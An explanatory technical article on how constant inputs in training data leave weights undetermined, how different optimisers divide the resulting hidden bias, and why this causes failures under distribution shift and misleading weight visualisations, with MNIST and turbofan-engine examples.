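# Constant inputs in training data: how they become hidden biases and fail under distribution shift

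## What a constant input is and how it differs from a misleading one

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, and people fit it to examples instead of writing it by hand. The numbers that go in are its inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or the readings of the sensors on an engine. A constant input is one that has the same value in every example the network learns from, like a corner pixel that is blank in every scanned digit or a sensor that shows the same reading on every flight. It can't help the network tell one example from another, so it is easy to ignore. But the network still has a number attached to that input, called a weight, and the examples don't determine its value. This makes no difference while the input stays the same, but the output can be badly wrong once the input changes.

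### How a network computes and learns

A unit, the basic part of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds its bias term, a number that is the same whatever the inputs are. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) compares the bias term to the intercept of a linear equation, the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. "Bias" here does not mean prejudice or the systematic error that statisticians call bias. Most units then pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation.

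Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The term "constant input" therefore applies to activations inside the network as well as to raw data. An activation that has the same value on every training example is a constant input to the next layer.

Training starts with random weights and, usually, bias terms of zero. Each example has a label, which is the right answer. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase or decrease in each weight and bias term would lower the loss, adjusts them all slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

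Language models learn in the same way from text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The model is usually a transformer, a stack of layers in which the activations at one token can depend on those at other tokens. If every training text starts with the same special token, the input at the first position is constant.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to sort cartoons of them. This is called covariate shift, because the inputs change but the rule linking input to label does not. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes it from label shift, where the mix of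 labels changes, and concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes.

### One sum, many weights

Take a unit with an input that equals c on every training example. That input and the bias term together contribute wc + b to the unit's sum. Now replace w with any other number w′, and set the bias term to b′ = b + (w − w′)c. Then

w′c + b′ = w′c + wc − w′c + b = wc + b.

The unit's sum is unchanged on every training example, so its activation, everything later layers compute from it, and the loss are unchanged too.

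Suppose c is 2 and the weighted input and bias term must add up to 5. This works with a weight of 0 and a bias term of 5, a weight of 2.5 and a bias term of 0, or a weight of 100 and a bias term of −195. These three units behave identically on every training example and on any test example where the input is still 2. At an input of 3, they give 5, 7.5 and 105.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it fit the data equally well. Here w and b are each non-identifiable and only their combination matters. With several constant inputs the combination is

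effective bias = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

which is one number for the data to determine and k + 1 numbers to make it from. The part that sits in the weights is a disguised bias. A constant of exactly zero is a special case: its product with the weight is zero whatever the weight is, so the bias term has to supply the whole amount, and the weight can be anything at all.

The identity also works in the other direction. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, put a 1 at the front of every input and treat the bias terms as the weights on it, which lets them analyse bias terms with mathematics built for weights alone. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, use the identity to explain why their networks could do without bias terms. In a ReLU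 network without bias terms, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so a picture and a dimmer copy of it always get the same label. But pictures often contain constant pixels, which Geiger and colleagues say "behave effectively as a bias in any hidden neuron". When they added bias terms to networks that classify small pictures of clothes, the effect was negligible. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because they give a second reason that would also account for the result, which is that people usually scale all the pictures to the same overall size beforehand.

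An experiment by Rubruck and colleagues comes closer to a test. Early in training, many networks output the average label whatever the input is. Simple linear networks did this only when they had bias terms, but image networks trained on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits did it even without them. Rubruck and colleagues then copied each class of digit into its own separate part of a larger picture, so that pictures from different classes had no content in common, and the behaviour disappeared. The shared content had apparently acted as a bias term. It was only roughly the same from picture to picture, which suggests that an input need not be perfectly constant to have this effect in practice. The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from pixels that never vary, because the rearrangement removed every kind of overlap at once.

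### The same problem in regression

Linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a straight-line formula to data, uses the formula of a single unit without the ReLU, and its intercept is the bias term. Adding a constant column causes perfect collinearity, which means that one column is an exact combination of others, with the intercept counting as a column of ones. *The dummy variable trap* (Goujard, 2008) gives the example of an X that is 2 for everybody. The intercept column is then exactly 0.5 times X, so the estimates cannot be computed. The usual formula for the slope divides the covariance of X and the outcome by the variance of X, and both are zero when X is constant.

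The textbook chapter *OLS Assumptions in Multiple Regression* shows how easy it is to add a constant input by mistake. Using a dataset of 420 schools, it adds a yes/no variable meant to mark schools whose classes are not small, defined as having at least 12 students per teacher. Every school in the data meets that threshold, so the variable equals 1 for all 420. The statistics program R drops the variable and prints "NA" where its coefficient should be.

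Training a neural network produces no such warning, because gradient descent never divides by the variance of an input. It starts and ends with a number for every weight, so a weight that the data did not determine looks like any other in the finished model. We therefore need to ask what value training leaves on such a weight, why people misread it when they inspect a network in the usual ways, and what happens to the output when the input starts to vary.

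The lecture notes *Collinearity and Multicollinearity* call strong correlation between the inputs irrelevant if you only want prediction. Belsley (1984), in *Collinearity and forecasting*, repeats this common claim with a condition, that collinearity won't harm forecasts as long as it continues into the forecast period. A review, *Collinearity*, warns that extrapolation is likely to be seriously wrong. These positions are compatible, because the prediction is safe as long as the pattern in the inputs holds. The regression output doesn't show how long it will hold.

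### Four ways for something never to vary

The simplest constant input is a raw measurement that never changes. NASA's C-MAPSS dataset contains simulated sensor readings from turbofan engines as they wear out, and engineers use it to test methods for predicting failures. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* (2026) lists seven of the 21 sensors as constant and analyses the other 14. But whether a sensor is constant depends on which of the dataset's four subsets you use. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (Cavus, 2025) reports that sensor 1 never changes in FD001 and FD003 but ranges from 445 to 518.67 in FD002 and FD004. The third operating setting is also constant in the first pair and ranges from 60 to 100 in the second. The difference comes from the simulation's design. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026)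 states that FD001 and FD003 each have one operating condition, while FD002 and FD004 each have six. A network trained on all the columns of FD001 and then run on FD002 would receive sensor 1 values that never appeared in its training data.

Preprocessing can also make an input constant. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes shrinking each handwritten digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centring it by its centre of mass in a picture of 28 by 28. This leaves the corners blank in every training and test picture. The file stores a blank pixel as 0, so in raw form it adds nothing to any unit's sum and can't act as a bias. But many people rescale the pictures by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, which turns 0 into about −0.42. The corner pixels can then act as a hidden bias, which an uncentred digit may disturb.

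In the third case, every input varies but some combination of them doesn't. Goujard has one column that is 1 for men and another that is 1 for women. Both vary, but their sum is always 1. Adding 10 to both weights and subtracting 10 from the bias term therefore changes no output for anyone in the data. But if a new form has neither box ticked, the output is 10 lower than it would have been with the original weights. A weighted combination that stays constant like this is an unvarying direction, and checking the columns one at a time will not find it.

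The last case is a condition that nobody recorded. For example, all the X-rays may come from one hospital, or all the electricity readings from one summer. Suppose demand for electricity follows y = a + βx + γs, where x is the temperature and s is 1 in summer and 0 in winter. A model trained only on x, with only summer data, will learn an intercept of a + γ. In winter the right intercept is a, so the model's forecasts are off by γ. Unlike the other three cases, this one has no column for the condition, so there is no stray weight to find. It is a concept shift, because the same temperature now corresponds to a different demand. The model may have no way to respond to this change, whereas a recorded constant input may make a model respond to a change it should ignore.

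### Spurious correlations and rare inputs

Constant inputs differ from spurious correlations, which much of the research on distribution shift is about. A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the label that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) creates one by tinting photographs so that the tint usually matches the class. A network can lower its loss by using the tint, so gradient descent pushes the weights towards using it. The training data therefore do determine those weights, but the weights can produce wrong predictions when the tint no longer matches the class.

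If every photograph instead has the same green tint, the tint does not help predict the class. Removing it and adjusting the bias terms to compensate leaves the training loss unchanged, whereas removing a tint that goes with the class would increase the loss. The tinting experiment also included a small number of photographs with a random tint, which provided a little evidence about what to do when tint and class disagree. A uniformly green training set provides none, because it contains no other tint.

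Those few randomly tinted photographs are an example of a rare input, one that rarely varies. An input that is 0 in 999,999 examples and 1 in the remaining one is not constant by the definition, so a regression will compute a slope for it, but that slope depends entirely on one label. *Collinearity and Multicollinearity* gives the variance of the slope as the variance of the noise in the labels divided by the sum of the squared distances of the input from its mean. Here that sum is 0.999999, so the standard error of the slope is about as large as the noise in a single label. If the input were 1 in half of the examples, the sum would be 250,000 and the standard error would be 500 times smaller.

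Gradient descent blurs the difference further. The loss is an average over a million examples, so the odd example's contribution to the gradient is divided by a million. For a single linear unit with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.1, the weight needs roughly ten million steps to get most of the way to its proper value. If training stops much sooner, the weight ends up nearly where it would have been if the input were always zero. Holding out a random fifth of the data for testing also has a one-in-five chance of removing the odd example, which would make the input constant in training.

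An input is constant only if it never varies, but one that barely varies can cause similar trouble. In Cavus's table of the engine data, the first operating setting stays within 0.0087 of zero throughout FD001 but reaches 42 in FD002. The setting isn't constant in either dataset, but a network trained on FD001 would have learned the setting's weight from variations about 4,800 times smaller than the largest values in FD002.

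## What training does to the weight on a constant input

The training data can determine the effective bias, but not how it divides between the bias term and the weight on a constant input. That division depends on the starting weights, the rule for adjusting them, any penalty on large weights, and the scale of the inputs. Each of these has a predictable effect, which can be worked out in a few lines of algebra when there is one constant input.

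Suppose the labels follow the rule y = x + 3z + 1. The input x varies, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but z is 3 in every training example, so every label equals x + 10. We fit a single linear unit, ax + wz + b, to these examples. The unit matches every label if a = 1 and 3w + b = 10. The true rule, with w = 3 and b = 1, is one of many solutions.

### The split under plain gradient descent

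Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's sum, averaged over the training examples. Raising b by a small amount raises the sum by the same amount, so the gradient for b is g. Raising w by a small amount raises the sum by c times as much, where c is the constant value of the input, so the gradient for w is cg. Gradient descent with step size η then makes these changes:

change in b = −ηg

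change in w = −ηcg = c × (change in b).

This is true at every step, so it is also true of the total change from the starting values w₀ and b₀:

w − w₀ = c(b − b₀).

The derivation doesn't assume a linear model or a particular loss. It applies to every unit that receives the constant input, in a network of any depth, even if each step uses a random batch of examples or the step size changes during training. If the constant input is an activation inside the network, its value may drift as the earlier layers train, and the relation then holds at each step but not for the total over all steps.

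Write B for the effective bias at the end of training and B₀ for its value at the start. Since B − B₀ = c(w − w₀) + (b − b₀), the change in b is (B − B₀)/(1 + c²). If everything starts at zero, this gives

b = B/(1 + c²) and w = cB/(1 + c²).

In the example, B is 10 and c is 3, so b ends at 1 and w ends at 3. The bias term contributes 1 of the needed 10, and the weight on z contributes the other 9. These values of w and b match the true rule only by coincidence. If the true rule were y = x − 2z + 16, the training labels would be exactly the same, and gradient descent would again end at w = 3 and b = 1.

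Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.01. At the start the output is 10 too low on average, so the first step raises b by 0.1 and w by 0.3. These changes raise the output by 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, which closes a tenth of the gap. Each later step closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) explains geometrically which solution training reaches. In a linear model with a squared-error loss, every gradient is a linear combination of the training examples, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination. Only one solution has this form, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If we count the bias term as a weight on an input of 1, the solution's w = 3 and b = 1 contribute 10 to this sum, whereas storing everything in the bias term (w = 0 and b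 = 10) would contribute 100.

Most networks start from random weights, and the final values of w and b depend on where they started. Rearranging the relation above gives w − cb = w₀ − cb₀, so this combination has the same value at the end of training as at the start. If w starts at −2 and b at 0, training ends with w = 2.8 and b = 1.6, which also produce the required output, since 3 × 2.8 + 1.6 = 10.

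The split also depends on the units of measurement. The share of the change that goes to the weight is c²/(1 + c²). If z is a length of 3 metres, that share is 90% when we record z in metres (c = 3), 99.999% in centimetres (c = 300) and 0.0009% in kilometres (c = 0.003). The trained unit gives the same outputs on the training data in all three cases.

With several constant inputs, each weight changes by its own constant times the change in b, and their joint share is

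(c₁² + … + cₖ²)/(1 + c₁² + … + cₖ²).

Ten inputs that are always 1 therefore take ten elevenths of the change between them, and the bias term takes the remaining eleventh.

### Adam and weight decay

Adam, the usual choice for training large networks, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. In the example, the gradient for w is always 3 times the gradient for b, but the division cancels this factor, so w and b move by the same amount at every step. (The steps differ slightly because Adam adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) Starting from zero, w and b each end at about 2.5, so the weight on z contributes about 7.5 of the needed 10. If c is negative, w and b move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

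In general, the weight's share under Adam is |c|/(1 + |c|). For a constant of 3, this is 75%, which is lower than under plain gradient descent. For a constant of 0.1, it is 9%, compared with 1% under plain gradient descent, so Adam stores more in the weight when the constant is small.

Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which the choice of optimiser determines whether the model works on new examples. One input equals the label, which is 1 or −1, two more inputs are always 1, and each example also has a few private inputs that are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The model has no bias term, so the two constant inputs take its place. AdaGrad, an optimiser related to Adam, gives the label input and both constant inputs the same positive weight. On a new example the private inputs contribute nothing, so the output is proportional to the label plus 2. This is either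 3 or 1, so the classifier labels every new example positive. Plain gradient descent makes no errors on new examples if the training set has more than a third as many positive examples as negative ones.

In this problem, the constant inputs are the same in training and testing, but the private inputs, which offset the constants' contribution during training, are absent in testing. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) describes another problem in which only one input indicates the class, and on that problem a variant of AdaGrad classifies new data better than gradient descent. We therefore can't rely on either kind of optimiser to divide an effective bias correctly.

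Weight decay shrinks weights towards zero during training, often through a penalty on the loss proportional to the sum of their squares. If the penalty covers both w and b, the penalised loss is lowest when w = cb. In the example, this again gives almost exactly w = 3 and b = 1, with both slightly reduced by the penalty. Unlike in plain gradient descent, the influence of the starting values fades. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, w − 3b shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves about every 690 steps.

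Many training programs exempt bias terms from decay. Only w is then penalised, so the best solution becomes w = 0 and b = 10, but training takes a long time to reach it. Each time decay lowers w by a small amount δ, the output becomes 3δ too low, and gradient descent corrects this by adding 0.9δ to w and 0.3δ to b, leaving w only 0.1δ lower than before. With the same step size and decay strength as before, w takes about 6,900 steps to halve. In general, halving takes 1 + c² times as long as it would for a weight that decays freely. A network trained for a moderate time will therefore still have a disguised bias, even though removing it would reduce the penalty.

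The table shows the outcomes for the running example. In each row the unit fits the training data perfectly, or very nearly.

| Training method | b | w | Part of the 10 carried by z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting at zero | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gradient descent, starting at w = −2 and b = 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Adam, starting at zero | about 2.5 | about 2.5 | about 7.5 |
| Gradient descent with weak decay on w and b, after long training | about 1 | about 3 | about 9 |
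| Gradient descent with weak decay on w only, after 6,900 further steps | about 5.5 | about 1.5 | about 4.5 |
| Gradient descent with weak decay on w only, after very long training | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under Adam, the result also depends on how the program applies weight decay. If it adds the penalty to the loss, long training leads to the same solution as gradient descent with that penalty. AdamW, a common version, instead shrinks the weights in a separate step. With AdamW, if the weight and the bias both start at zero and both decay, they stay equal, and each ends near 2.5.

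### Weights that never move

If the constant is zero, the gradient for its weight is 0 × g, which is zero at every step. The weight is therefore frozen at its random starting value, however wrong that value is. Adam doesn't help, because dividing a gradient of zero still gives zero. The frozen weight also follows from the earlier relation that gradient descent preserves w − cb, which equals w when c is zero.

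Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive the general result for linear networks. They rotate the inputs into separate directions, each of which gradient descent learns independently of the others. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, the sum of the squared values that the training data take along it. Leaving out the effect of noisy labels, the distance between a weight and its correct value shrinks in proportion to

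e^(−λt/τ),

where t is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the step size. Gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues quickly and directions with small ones slowly. If λ is zero the exponential stays at 1 and nothing changes. Advani and Saxe call the set of these directions the "frozen subspace".

Their result also covers disguised biases. In the running example, b acts as the weight on an input that is always 1. The combination z − 3 × 1 is zero on every training example, so its eigenvalue is zero, and training can't change the matching combination of weights, w − 3b.

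Advani and Saxe mainly study frozen directions with a different cause, having fewer training examples than inputs. Twenty examples can span at most 20 directions, so a model with 100 inputs has at least 80 directions in which it learns nothing. (A hidden layer with more units than there are training examples has frozen directions for the same reason.) New examples do vary along these directions, so the random starting weights cause errors on ordinary test data, and larger starting weights cause larger errors. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) restate the result for two-layer linear networks and use small starting weights, which keep the effect negligible.

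*Minnorm training* (2018) tested the harm in deep linear networks with large starting weights. Ordinary gradient descent left the weights in the frozen subspace in place. A training method that minimises the size of the weights eventually matched the test error of a linear model from which the researchers had removed the frozen weights by hand, so the frozen weights accounted for the gap in test error. An input that is zero in both the training data and the test data would cause no such gap, because the product of input and weight is zero on every example. The random weight has an effect only when the input becomes non-zero, and an attacker who can alter that input may be able to exploit it.

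Weight decay is the exception, since it shrinks a weight whether or not the data provide a gradient, but it can be slow. AdamW in PyTorch has a default step size of 0.001 and a default decay of 0.01. Together they remove a hundred-thousandth of a weight at each step, so a frozen weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Ten passes through 60,000 training examples in batches of 64 take about 9,400 steps, which would leave 91% of the starting value. Adding a penalty on weight size to the loss is also called weight decay, but under Adam it works much faster, because the penalty is the frozen weight's only gradient and Adam rescales it to a normal size. With a step size of 0.001, a frozen weight of 0.05 would be near zero after roughly 50 steps.

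### Blank pixels in handwritten digits

Preprocessing can turn a constant zero input into a nonzero one, as it does with the MNIST digits. In the raw images, some pixels are always 0, and gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights on them. The usual normalisation turns those zeros into about −0.42, so gradient descent changes these weights whenever it changes the bias term. The network can still compute the same functions, because suitable bias terms can compensate for the shift, but training now stores part of the effective bias in the weights on those pixels.

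*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) found that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 pictures, training and test sets together. *MNIST Digit Classification*, a programming notebook, removes the constant columns from the 60,000 training pictures and then fits a linear classifier. According to its log, the classifier has 717 non-zero weights, which implies 67 constant pixels in the training set. Both counts can be correct if two pixels are blank in every training picture but contain ink in at least one test picture, so even the standard test set seems to include a very small shift of this kind.

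The 67 constant pixels each have the value −0.424, so their squares sum to about 12, compared with 1 for the bias term's constant input of 1. Under plain gradient descent, the weights on these pixels therefore account for 12/13, or about 92%, of any change in a first-layer unit's effective bias, and the bias term accounts for the other 8%. To raise the effective bias by 1, gradient descent adds 0.077 to the bias term and subtracts 0.032 from each of the 67 weights. PyTorch starts the weights of such a layer at random values between −0.036 and 0.036, so the change to each weight is about as large as these initial values.

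Adam places about 97% of the change on the constant pixels. Some people instead scale brightness from −1 to 1, which puts blank pixels at −1. Plain gradient descent would then place 67/68 of the change, or 98.5%, on the constant pixels. These figures include only pixels that never vary. Many others are blank in nearly every picture, and gradient descent moves their weights in much the same way, although the few pictures with ink there provide some information about what those weights should be.

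Geiger and colleagues remark that constant pixels act as a bias, and their example is the top-left pixel of MNIST, which is always black. The calculation also shows that this is true of that pixel only if the preprocessing shifts the brightness values, because the rescaling they describe leaves black at 0.

### Standardising each column separately

People often standardise each column in a table of measurements by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a constant column, this means dividing zero by zero. StandardScaler, in the Python library scikit-learn, divides by 1 instead, so the column becomes zero on all the training data and its weight is frozen.

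In the running example, standardising replaces z with z − 3. The bias term then has to supply the whole 10, and the weight on the new input stays at its starting value w₀. In terms of the original z, the unit computes

ax + w₀(z − 3) + 10.

If w₀ is zero, the output no longer depends on z, but if w₀ is random, it still does, by an amount unrelated to the labels. Standardising removes the hidden bias but can leave a weight that training doesn't change.

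People also commonly delete constant columns before training. The documentation for *DropConstantFeatures*, a tool in the Python library Feature-engine, calls this "a key step" because such columns are rarely useful for prediction. Often people delete them only to avoid an error. For example, *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) removes the constant pixels of MNIST when computing correlations between pixels, because a correlation with a constant is undefined.

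A column that barely varies causes the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes small differences huge. Take a pixel that is blank in 59,999 training pictures and faintly grey in one. After standardising, its value is about −0.004 in the blank pictures and about 245 in the other, however faint the grey is. If the grey has a brightness of 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a test picture with full ink in the same place would produce a value of about 62,000. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* leaves its pixels unstandardised because standardising would "artificially amplify background noise".

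The first operating setting in the engine data would cause the same problem. If we standardise it with the mean and standard deviation from the subset where it barely varies, its value of 42 in another subset becomes at least 4,800. A weight of 0.01, which looks negligible, would then add at least 48 to a unit's sum.

### Why networks learn the constant first

A constant input also makes the effective bias change faster during training. Each step changes it by −η(1 + c²)g, whereas a bias term alone would change by −ηg. In the running example, that is ten times as fast. With a step size of 0.01, the effective bias is within 1% of its target after 44 steps, while the weight on x has covered only about 36% of the distance to its target. The unit then computes roughly 10 + 0.36x, so its average output is already close to the average label.

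Rubruck and colleagues show that this also happens in networks of many units. Their "optimal constant solution" is the best answer a network can give while ignoring the input, which for a squared-error loss is the average label. They prove that deep linear networks learn this solution before anything else, under symmetry conditions that their artificial task meets exactly and ordinary pictures meet only roughly. The proof splits what the network has to learn into components and shows that the network learns a component faster the stronger it is in the data. The constant component is the strongest, and adding a bias term makes it stronger still, even if the bias term starts at zero.

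A similar explanation applies to the image networks that learned the average label first without any bias terms. In MNIST, Rubruck and colleagues found a single dominant pattern of similarity between pictures. It was nearly the same for every picture, much like the pattern a bias term would add. The rearranged digits, on which the networks no longer learned the average label first, lacked this pattern. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and CelebA, a set of pictures of faces, gave results similar to ordinary MNIST.

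Rubruck and colleagues also tested people. Ten participants spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets, and early on they chose the most common plants too often, as the networks had. A second group of 46 showed the same pattern. Rubruck and colleagues point out that these results don't identify the mechanism in people, which might be something like a bias term or a response to features that the stimuli share.

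How fast a network learns a constant also depends on the layer where the constant enters. In a two-layer linear network, the output layer's bias can change the output at full speed from the first step. A first-layer bias and a constant raw input both affect the output only through the second layer's weights. Because those weights start small, both are learned slowly at first. A deep network may therefore store much of the average label in its output layer before the first-layer weights have moved far. The 92% for MNIST is a share of the change in a first-layer unit, so it does not mean that 92% of the network's average answer is stored on blank pixels.

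The output layer has inputs that behave partly like constants as well. ReLU and several similar functions produce mostly positive activations, so the average activation is above zero even though the individual values vary. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, call this average the "activation bias", which is separate from a bias term. The connection to constant inputs is clearest if we split the gradient for the weight on such an activation into two parts:

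(mean activation) × g + (covariance of the activation with the slope of the loss).

For a true constant, the covariance is zero, so only the first part remains. For a varying activation, the first part pushes the weight exactly as a constant input would, while the covariance lets the data correct the weight later.

Peng and colleagues tested the effect by training pairs of identical networks to imitate a fixed third network. In one network of each pair, they subtracted a number (0.230 for ReLU) from every activation to bring the average near zero. The unmodified network learned faster at first, but the shifted one overtook it and finished with a lower loss.

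Their analysis of a single trainable layer suggests why. If all the activations have mean μ, the mean adds μ² to every entry of the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves. With m activations, this increases the curvature in one direction by mμ², which equals the sum of squared constants in the split formula. For 1,000 ReLU activations with a mean of 0.230, this is about 53. A bias term contributes 1, so the weights on these activations would take about 98% of the change that comes from the means alone. Greater curvature also requires smaller steps. In the running example, gradient descent becomes unstable at step sizes above 2/(1 + c²) = 0.2, whereas without z the limit would be 2.

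Peng and colleagues also trained larger models. In a transformer that classifies photographs, the shifted version was behind early in training but ended with higher test accuracy. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that they retrained from scratch, reached a loss about 0.01 lower with the shift. The ordinary version of GPT-2 Small had no early advantage, which they suggest may be due to its small starting weights.

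These larger experiments are weaker evidence about constants than the imitation experiments. Peng and colleagues subtracted the average activation across each layer, recomputed for each input, rather than a fixed number. That average therefore varies between inputs and can carry information. In a separate test with a network that reconstructs pictures, the average alone produced a recognisable image early in training. The improvement in the larger models could therefore come from removing the constant part of the activations, the varying part, or both.

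## Why pictures of weights mislead

People often start by plotting a trained network's weights to find out what it has learned. Scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* does this for handwritten digits. Each first-layer unit has 784 weights, one per pixel, which the code displays as a 28-by-28 image where brighter means more positive. People hope to see strokes or edges that show what the unit responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) notes that such pictures are common for the first layer of vision networks, where the inputs are just colours, and rare for deeper layers. When there were too many connections to look at, Voss and colleagues generally picked the ones with the largest weights.

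Picking large weights makes sense only if the size of a weight indicates how much the unit uses the input. For a constant input it doesn't. Take two training examples and subtract one weighted sum from the other. The bias term cancels, and what remains is

w₁(x₁ − x₁′) + w₂(x₂ − x₂′) + …

If an input has the same value in every training example, its weight has no effect on the difference between any two training outputs, whether that weight is 0.01 or 1,000. In the earlier example, every label equals x + 10, z is always 3, and gradient descent from zero gives x a weight of 1 and z a weight of 3. All the differences between outputs on the training data come from x, but a plot of the weights would make z look three times as important.

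### The borders of MNIST pictures

The border of an MNIST weight picture depends on the preprocessing. The scikit-learn example divides the brightness by 255, which leaves blank pixels at 0, so weights on pixels that are always blank get no gradient from the data. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Zero gradient in firt layer*, a contributor plotted the gradient as a picture and attributed its zeros to the blank borders. The scikit-learn example also penalises large weights, but so weakly that the border weights shrink by less than 1% in its eight passes through the data. The extreme corners of its pictures therefore show the random starting weights, almost unchanged. The example's page suggests that if weights look unstructured, "maybe some were not used at all", which is correct for these pixels.

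The usual normalisation makes blank pixels negative and produces a tint instead. When gradient descent raises a unit's effective bias, it lowers the weights on all the constant pixels equally. For a rise of 1, this shift is about as large as the random starting values. The speckle is still there, but the whole border is darker in a unit whose effective bias rose and brighter in one whose effective bias fell. No training picture has ink on those pixels, so the unit can't have learned from the data to respond to digits that stay clear of the edge, even though a dark border suggests it did.

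*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) includes pictures of the weights from two networks. One network was trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty on large weights, and its weights have a clear structure and are close to zero at the border. The other is a Bayesian network, which draws its weights at random, favouring values that fit the data and that are likely under a chosen starting distribution, the prior. Its weights look like noise everywhere, including at the border. Yet Bayesian networks did about as well as ordinary ones on the standard test digits.

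Izmailov and colleagues prove that if an input is always zero, the Bayesian method draws that input's weight from the prior, while the penalty in ordinary training pulls the weight to zero. A clean border is therefore evidence of a penalty (or of very small starting weights), not that the network learned from examples to ignore the border.

Their result also applies to any combination of pixels that stays constant, even if each pixel in it varies. When they measured the Bayesian weights along directions in which the training pictures barely vary, the spread matched the prior's almost exactly. Some of the noise in the middle of a picture of the weights is therefore as irrelevant to the training outputs as the noise at the border, but nobody can pick it out by eye, because it is spread over pixels whose weights also affect those outputs.

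The size of the starting weights can determine whether a picture of the weights looks meaningful. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) plotted the weights of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, on MNIST. The baseline network's weights looked like noise under a common starting scheme, which has a standard deviation of about 0.036 for 784 inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.001, they showed faint outlines of digits. The first network may well have learned similar outlines, hidden by what remained of its larger random starting weights.

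Small weights do sometimes coincide with unused pixels. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) deleted the smallest weights of an MNIST classifier and mapped the average size of the first-layer weights. The values were smallest in the corners, which the paper attributes to the digits rarely reaching them. We would expect this if the corner weights started small and the others grew. Small weights would be a less reliable sign of unused pixels in a network that had stored part of its effective bias in the corners.

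Pixels that only rarely contain ink can end up with large weights. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) studied bilinear networks, whose units multiply two weighted sums together, which allows an exact formula to turn the weights into pictures. Without measures against overfitting, the pictures had large values near the edge, where ink is rare. They suspect overfitting to a few odd digits. Adding random noise to each layer's inputs during training removed these values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. A follow-up, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), found that more input noise made the pictures look more like digits. Noise also makes every input vary, so a useless weight on a blank pixel starts to raise the training loss.

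### A weight vector is a filter

Weights can mislead even when every input varies. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) wrote *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for neuroscientists who fit classifiers to brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where in the brain something happens. Suppose one sensor records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, using weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is the same size as the first's, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

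In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the second channel is almost uncorrelated with the class (0.04, against 0.83 for the first), but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. The combined output correlates with the class at 0.92 because the second channel cancels noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter, meaning a way to combine the inputs to extract a signal. They use the term pattern for a different set of numbers, which measures how strongly the signal appears in each input.

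They also show how to get from one to the other. Let x be the inputs with their averages subtracted, W the filter, and s = Wᵀx the extracted signal. We want the pattern A that best describes the inputs in terms of the signal:

x = As + noise,

where the noise is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives ΣₓW on the left and AΣₛ on the right, where Σₓ is the table of covariances between the inputs and Σₛ is the same for the signals. Therefore

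A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹.

With a single output, the entry for each input is its covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the heartbeat example, if the signal has a variance of 1 and the heartbeat has an independent variance of 9, the rows of Σₓ are (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying them by the weights 1 and −1 gives 1 and 0, so the pattern correctly leaves out the second sensor.

A constant input always has a value of exactly zero in the pattern. It never varies from its average, so its covariance with every input is zero. Its row of Σₓ is therefore all zeros, and multiplying that row by any weights gives zero. For the unit with a weight of 1 on x and 3 on the constant input z, the rows of Σₓ are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the pattern is 1 for x and 0 for z.

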